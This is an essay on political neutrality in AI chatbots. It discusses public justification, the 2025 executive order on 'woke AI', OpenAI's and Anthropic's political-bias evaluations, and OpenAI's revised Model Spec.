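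A regulator who imposes no standard has in a sense chosen the bank's standard, predicted repayment, because the regulator can foresee the result and could prevent it. A defender of the argument can accept this and still hold that coercing people needs a stronger justification than leaving them alone. This reply is good when the critic is a stranger in a restaurant, but it is weaker for a legislature, since some law on lending will be in force whatever the legislature does, and courts will enforce that law against people who reject the standard behind it.

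Democracies usually handle such disagreements by voting, within limits that protect individual rights. Requiring a standard that nobody could reasonably reject would give a veto to whichever reasonable party wanted the least change. Majorities can still be wrong, and Neuman points out that popularity wouldn't make a discriminatory policy just. A vote can decide which standard officials will enforce while leaving critics free to say it is the wrong one.

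### Political opinion as a protected trait

The problem is hardest when the disputed standard concerns politics. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights both prohibit states from discriminating on the basis of political opinion, as well as race, sex and religion. Political neutrality is therefore partly a matter of equal treatment. American law protects political opinion less consistently, and Title VII doesn't mention it.

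The treaties protect people who hold opinions, but they don't protect the opinions from criticism. A state may not deny someone a driving licence for belonging to an opposition party, but its ministers may say that the party's budget figures are wrong. Similarly, a chatbot treats users unequally if it gives careless tax advice to those who mention voting conservative, but not if it tells everyone the same unwelcome fact about a conservative tax plan.

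Most complaints about political bias concern how a model handles views, and people mean at least four things by neutrality. They may want equal space for each side, equally good help for users on each side, accuracy whichever side it favours, or silence.

Suppose a government proposes a carbon tax and a voter asks a chatbot for a briefing. Some opponents think the tax would hurt poor households, and others deny that human activity is warming the planet. Under a standard of equal space, the deniers might get half of the briefing, while under a standard of accuracy they would get a sentence or two explaining that the evidence is against them. If the voter's neighbour asks for the strongest speech against the tax, equal quality of help requires the chatbot to write it as well as it would write one in favour, and accuracy requires the speech to rest on the harm to poor households rather than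 on false claims about the climate. A chatbot that answers neither request treats the neighbours alike, but it leaves both uninformed, which tends to help whichever side gains when voters know less.

In this example, accuracy seems the right standard for the cause of warming, and equal quality of help seems right for the speech. It is harder to decide which disputes are like the cause of warming and which are like the choice of a tax. Many political questions mix facts and values so closely that people also disagree about how to classify them.

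Neuman warns of a less visible failure, in which training teaches a model to acknowledge every side and then recommend a compromise. Such a moderate answer looks neutral, but it may hide that people fall into several camps whose values can't be reconciled. On abortion, for instance, the middle position is itself a position that many people on both sides reject.

### The American order on "woke AI"

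In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools and bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into their answers unless a user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Contracts must require the supplier to pay for removing its model if the agency cancels because the supplier broke these terms and did not fix the breach.

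The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask suppliers for items such as an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its limits, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The guidance sets no required test or minimum score for models. Suppliers mostly have to disclose how they built and checked their models, and agencies have to judge for themselves whether the models follow the principles.

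The order's principle of neutrality names only one ideology as an example, "diversity, equity and inclusion", and associates it with ideas that include unconscious bias and systemic racism. Both ideas include factual claims that researchers test. If a federal analyst asked whether lenders treat Black applicants worse, truth-seeking would require the model to report the evidence, but the supplier might worry that an agency would regard the answer as ideological. The order would have been easier to defend as neutral if it had also listed dogmas from the right.

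Democrats criticised the order as censorship, and Senator Edward Markey urged AI companies to fight it. Its supporters point out that it covers only what the government buys, and that companies can sell other models to everyone else. Any customer may be selective, but *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* gives a reason for holding the government to a stricter standard than a private buyer when it spends taxpayers' money. The article's main argument also makes the order look hard to justify, because the order puts a great deal of money behind a demand based on a view of diversity policies that many people reject.

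Conservatives have evidence for their complaint. In a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. Both Democrats and Republicans saw it (Harrison, 2025), so the result is unlikely to come only from partisan resentment. Harrison adds that instructions can move many models towards a more neutral stance that more users trust. But the study measured perceptions, and users' ratings alone can't show whether an answer seems slanted because it is slanted or because the facts on that topic suit one party better.

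Some people who complain about bias are asking for a particular answer rather than neutrality. In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from four AI companies because chatbots had placed Donald Trump last when asked to rank five recent presidents on antisemitism. There is no neutral ranking to check the result against. A chatbot could reasonably describe each president's record and leave the ranking to the user.

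### How OpenAI tests for political bias

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its own test of political bias in October 2025. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from American party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal version asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die, and the charged conservative version refers to an invasion. Under this test, the model may adapt its tone, but its coverage and facts should stay the same across all five versions.

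Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

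Among the older models, o3's worst score was 0.138 and GPT-4o's was 0.107, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, where it usually meant personal opinions, one-sided coverage or escalation.

Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models may agree more readily with liberals, which would fit what users perceived in Hall's study. The liberal questions may also have been more provocative, which is hard to rule out because nobody has a scale for making two political insults equally strong.

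OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations are not about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones, which is the rate a user who mostly discusses politics would want to know.

None of the five faults is factual error, so a model could politely repeat a falsehood and lose no points unless the grader treated it as one-sided coverage. That fault also applies only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Somebody must decide which viewpoints are legitimate, just as somebody must decide which theories of justice are reasonable, and here the company that made the models decided. The journalist Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that the paper reveals something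 different from what OpenAI's talk of objectivity suggests. This is fair, since most of the faults concern manner, such as voicing opinions or echoing a user's anger. Reducing them is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the content of an answer objective.

### How Anthropic tests for even-handedness

A month later, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which adapts the matched-pair design. Each pair consists of two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as requests to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and for the Republicans'. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A pair counts as even-handed if the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the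 other would get a low score.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without the standing instructions that companies normally give their chatbots, while the other four had theirs. Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5's score may understate how even-handed ChatGPT was at the time, and all six models are now old.

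Two other measures show why a single score isn't enough. Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, Sonnet in 35%, Grok in 34% and Llama in 31%. A student who asks for a persuasive speech may not want it full of caveats, so a higher figure isn't always better. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok to 9% for Llama, with Opus at 5% and Sonnet at 3%.

Anthropic used its own model, Sonnet, to grade its rivals' models, which invites suspicion. To address this, it had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same answers. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet about even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. This is decent evidence that the scores don't depend on Anthropic's grader. But if most models lean the same way politically, both graders may overlook a slant that a conservative reader would notice.

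The test measures equal quality of help fairly well, but it doesn't measure accuracy, which Anthropic also wants from Claude. A model that wrote equally polished essays for and against the claim that humans are warming the planet could get full marks. The headline score also doesn't show which party a model's failures favoured. Anthropic acknowledges that the test covers mainly American politics and only the first reply in a conversation, and that other measures might give quite different results.

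Anthropic has also trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This fifth idea of neutrality can conflict with accuracy. When one party is right about a fact, a model that states the fact plainly will sound like that party, so a model rewarded for sounding like neither party may learn to be vague.

Both companies' tests assume that a neutral answer exists and that models can get closer to it. Murray-Rust and colleagues reject this assumption. They draw on feminist writing about knowledge, which holds that everyone has a standpoint and that claims to have none often disguise the outlook of the powerful. Their example is software that enforces a rule that users must give their real names. Whether or not the software is biased against some groups, enforcing the rule requires a position on what counts as a real name. They want companies to admit and defend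 such positions. This criticism and the executive order come from roughly opposite sides, but both accuse companies of passing off a contested outlook as neutral. A company that states its outlook can still test whether its model helps opponents of that outlook as well as supporters.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and the user's choice

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Fairness isn't one of them. The closest are human agency, which includes respect for people's freedom to form their own views, and care, which includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected.

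OpenAI's new Spec keeps objectivity as a strong default on political and moral questions. According to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like. This rule is sensible because a chatbot that flattered users based on their inferred politics would seem neutral to each of them while telling different people different things. OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

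A model can't easily stay neutral by staying silent either. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the February 2025 version of the Model Spec already held that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

OpenAI's reason for leaving viewpoints to users resembles the argument from public justification. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*. But the company still has to make some judgments. It writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also lists protecting the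 company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, which gives OpenAI a reason to prefer a neutrality that offends few customers or officials. OpenAI has held feedback sessions with groups across the political spectrum, according to its *Intellectual freedom by design*. The sessions may reveal complaints the company would otherwise miss, but the groups have no vote.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. This matters for neutrality because almost everyone accepts the general principle, and the disputes are about cases such as how much space the briefing on the carbon tax should give to people who deny the science.

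Letting users choose a viewpoint works best when they live with the result themselves. A voter who asks for a one-sided speech knows what she is getting, but an employer who asks a model to rank Daniel and Maria is choosing a standard for two people who had no say in it. The February 2025 Spec seems to have recognised this difference. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Uphold fairness" among the rules that rank above users' choices, and the objective point of view among the defaults that users can change. The new version keeps essentially the same order of authority, so an employer probably still can't switch fairness off. But the rule doesn't settle whether Maria's two missing years should count against her, and neither she nor Daniel has any say in how OpenAI interprets it.
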